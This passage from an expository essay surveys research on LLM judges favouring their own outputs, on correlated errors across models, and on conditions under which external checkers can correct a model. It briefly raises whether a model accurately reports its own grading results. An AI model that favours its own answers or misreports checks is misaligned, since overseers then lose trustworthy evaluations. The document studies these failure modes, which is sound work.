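An independent evaluator is also useful when it disagrees with the first, which a copy would never do. It rejects 63 of the correct answers and 63 of the wrong ones that the first evaluator accepted. For those 126 answers, the probability of being correct falls from 87.5% to 50%, which is a good reason to look them up.

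### Whether models favour their own text

A model that marks its own answers might be lenient because it recognises its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this with summaries of news articles in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024). They showed pairs of summaries to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Each pair had one summary by the model itself and one by a person or another model. In separate prompts, they asked the model which summary was better and which one it had written.

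Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, in a roughly linear relationship. The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources and then swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring whichever summary was labelled as their own. There was no clear effect on the other set or for Llama 2.

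Llama 2 also reversed its preference 89% of the time when the two summaries changed places, and GPT-4 did so 25% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the results over both orders to correct for this. They acknowledged that they had not controlled for the summaries' quality, so a model that preferred its own summary may have been right. But they also found that two models comparing their summaries sometimes each preferred its own. If one summary was better, one of the models must have been wrong.

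Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that such tests count general incompetence as favouritism. They looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a competing one, and measured how often the judge still voted for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competing one. If the judge voted for the substitute just as often, it had shown no special preference for itself.

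On 50 exam questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer an average probability of 62% when the alternative was right. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%, so only the difference of 19 percentage points could be self-preference. Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no difference on the questions it had answered wrongly. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after correcting for how models rated wrong answers from other models.

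When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiments, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less favourable to their own inferior summaries than to those of other models. This seriously challenges the earlier finding, though each result covers fewer than 200 summaries, and the label "inferior" came from another model, GPT-5. Roytburg and colleagues do not deny that self-preference exists, and some larger models still showed it after the correction.

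For someone relying on a model's verdict about its own answer, the total failure rate matters more than how much of it is favouritism. Qwen2.5-72B did worse than chance on those 50 questions. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. If the model favours text it recognises, hiding the author or using another judge should help, but if it cannot answer the question, the judge needs information the model lacks. That fits the self-correction experiments in which models reviewing their answers without outside help often made them worse.

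### Whether different models make different mistakes

Even a judge from another company may not provide that information. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on the public Helm leaderboard and 349 on Hugging Face's. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong.

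When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which mostly used questions with ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random. Some of this agreement would probably occur even between models with nothing in common, because test writers include tempting wrong options. But two models that choose the same wrong option are still poor checks on each other, whatever the reason.

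More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when they came from different companies. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, models on Helm from the same developer agreed only about 2 percentage points more than models from different developers. Two models from different companies, with no public sign of a connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Switching to another company's model therefore provides less independence than one might expect.

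A judge's approval is weaker evidence when the judge tends to make the same errors as the model it evaluates. Suppose the judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own, and is wrong on half the questions that the first model gets wrong. If the two choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers. If they agreed only a third of the time, it would accept about 17%. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 3 in the first case and 5.4 in the second. Its approval would then raise a 70% prior that an answer is correct to 87.5% in the first case and 92.6% in the second.

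Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used strong models' answers as the answer key. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and the overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company. They also underestimated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers wrong when their own answers were wrong, so a judge's score is least trustworthy for the models that outperform it.

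### Corrections from outside the model

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes two ways that facts can correct a model's output. The first is through the training text. People have spent centuries checking reports, repeating measurements and fixing mistakes, and much of what they wrote reflects those corrections. A model trained on it can inherit the benefit, which Reynolds calls derivative answerability. This depends on the writers having corrected their claims against the facts. Propagandists also revise their texts, but to make them more persuasive, and a model can inherit the effects of those revisions too.

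The second way, live answerability, requires a current route from the facts to the output, such as a database search, a sensor or a program the model can run. Without one, an error discovered after training cannot change what the model outputs. This is also true of models trained on checkable answers, because the checker that corrected them during training is no longer available when someone asks about today's figures.

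A live route may still fail to correct anything, so Reynolds assesses the model together with any records, tools, checkers and human reviewers used for the task. He gives five conditions for what he calls corrective control. Suppose a chatbot gives a drug dose as 500 mg when the current formulary, the official list of medicines, gives 50 mg.

1. *Target access.* Information about the fact has to reach the arrangement. It will not if the search returns an old edition with a different dose.
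2. *Detectability.* Something has to register the mismatch against a standard it can consult. A checker that looks only at whether the reply is fluent will miss it.
3. *Independence of the checking route.* The check must not simply reproduce the error. It will if the page it consults was copied from the chatbot's own earlier answer.
4. *Attribution.* The mismatch has to be specific enough to guide a response. "Something in this reply is wrong" may lead the model to change the name of the drug instead.
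5. *Effective uptake.* The arrangement has to be able to improve the output in time. It cannot if the program displays the first answer regardless.

All five conditions must hold along a single connected path, though each can hold to different degrees. In Reynolds's example, a monitor correctly detects that a thermometer has drifted, but everyone ignores its alerts, so the arrangement has no corrective control.

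Reynolds proposes measuring independence by how often the checker repeats the model's error when the model is wrong and how often it interferes with correct answers. The same kinds of figures determined how useful a second verdict was. He notes that a separate checker can repeat the model's errors, while the model itself may avoid them if it receives information from an independent source. Generating many answers and choosing the most common one makes the output more consistent but adds no independent information about the facts.

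This account handles the case that Romanchuk and Bondar's definition excludes, because independence comes in degrees and a fallible checker can have some of it. How well the account predicts performance is less clear. Reynolds expects that access to records will help with questions about medical guidelines but not questions that require a measurement from a particular patient. He describes experiments that could disprove this but has not yet run them on real systems.

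A verdict can also be reliable without live correction. A model that learned arithmetic from a good checker may be right about 7 × 8 every time, and the answer will not change. But corrections learned in training go out of date when the facts change, as they do with drug guidelines and office-holders. A user who notices such a mistake can correct the chatbot for the rest of the conversation, but the next user may receive the same error if the system does not store the correction.

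A system can do better than Roxanne if its report on its own accuracy depends on how accurate it was. Suppose a model submits its 1,000 answers to a separate grading program, which compares them with an answer key, and the model then outputs "70% correct". This figure would have been lower if more answers had been wrong. The user still has to trust the model to report the result accurately, unless she can read the grading program's log.
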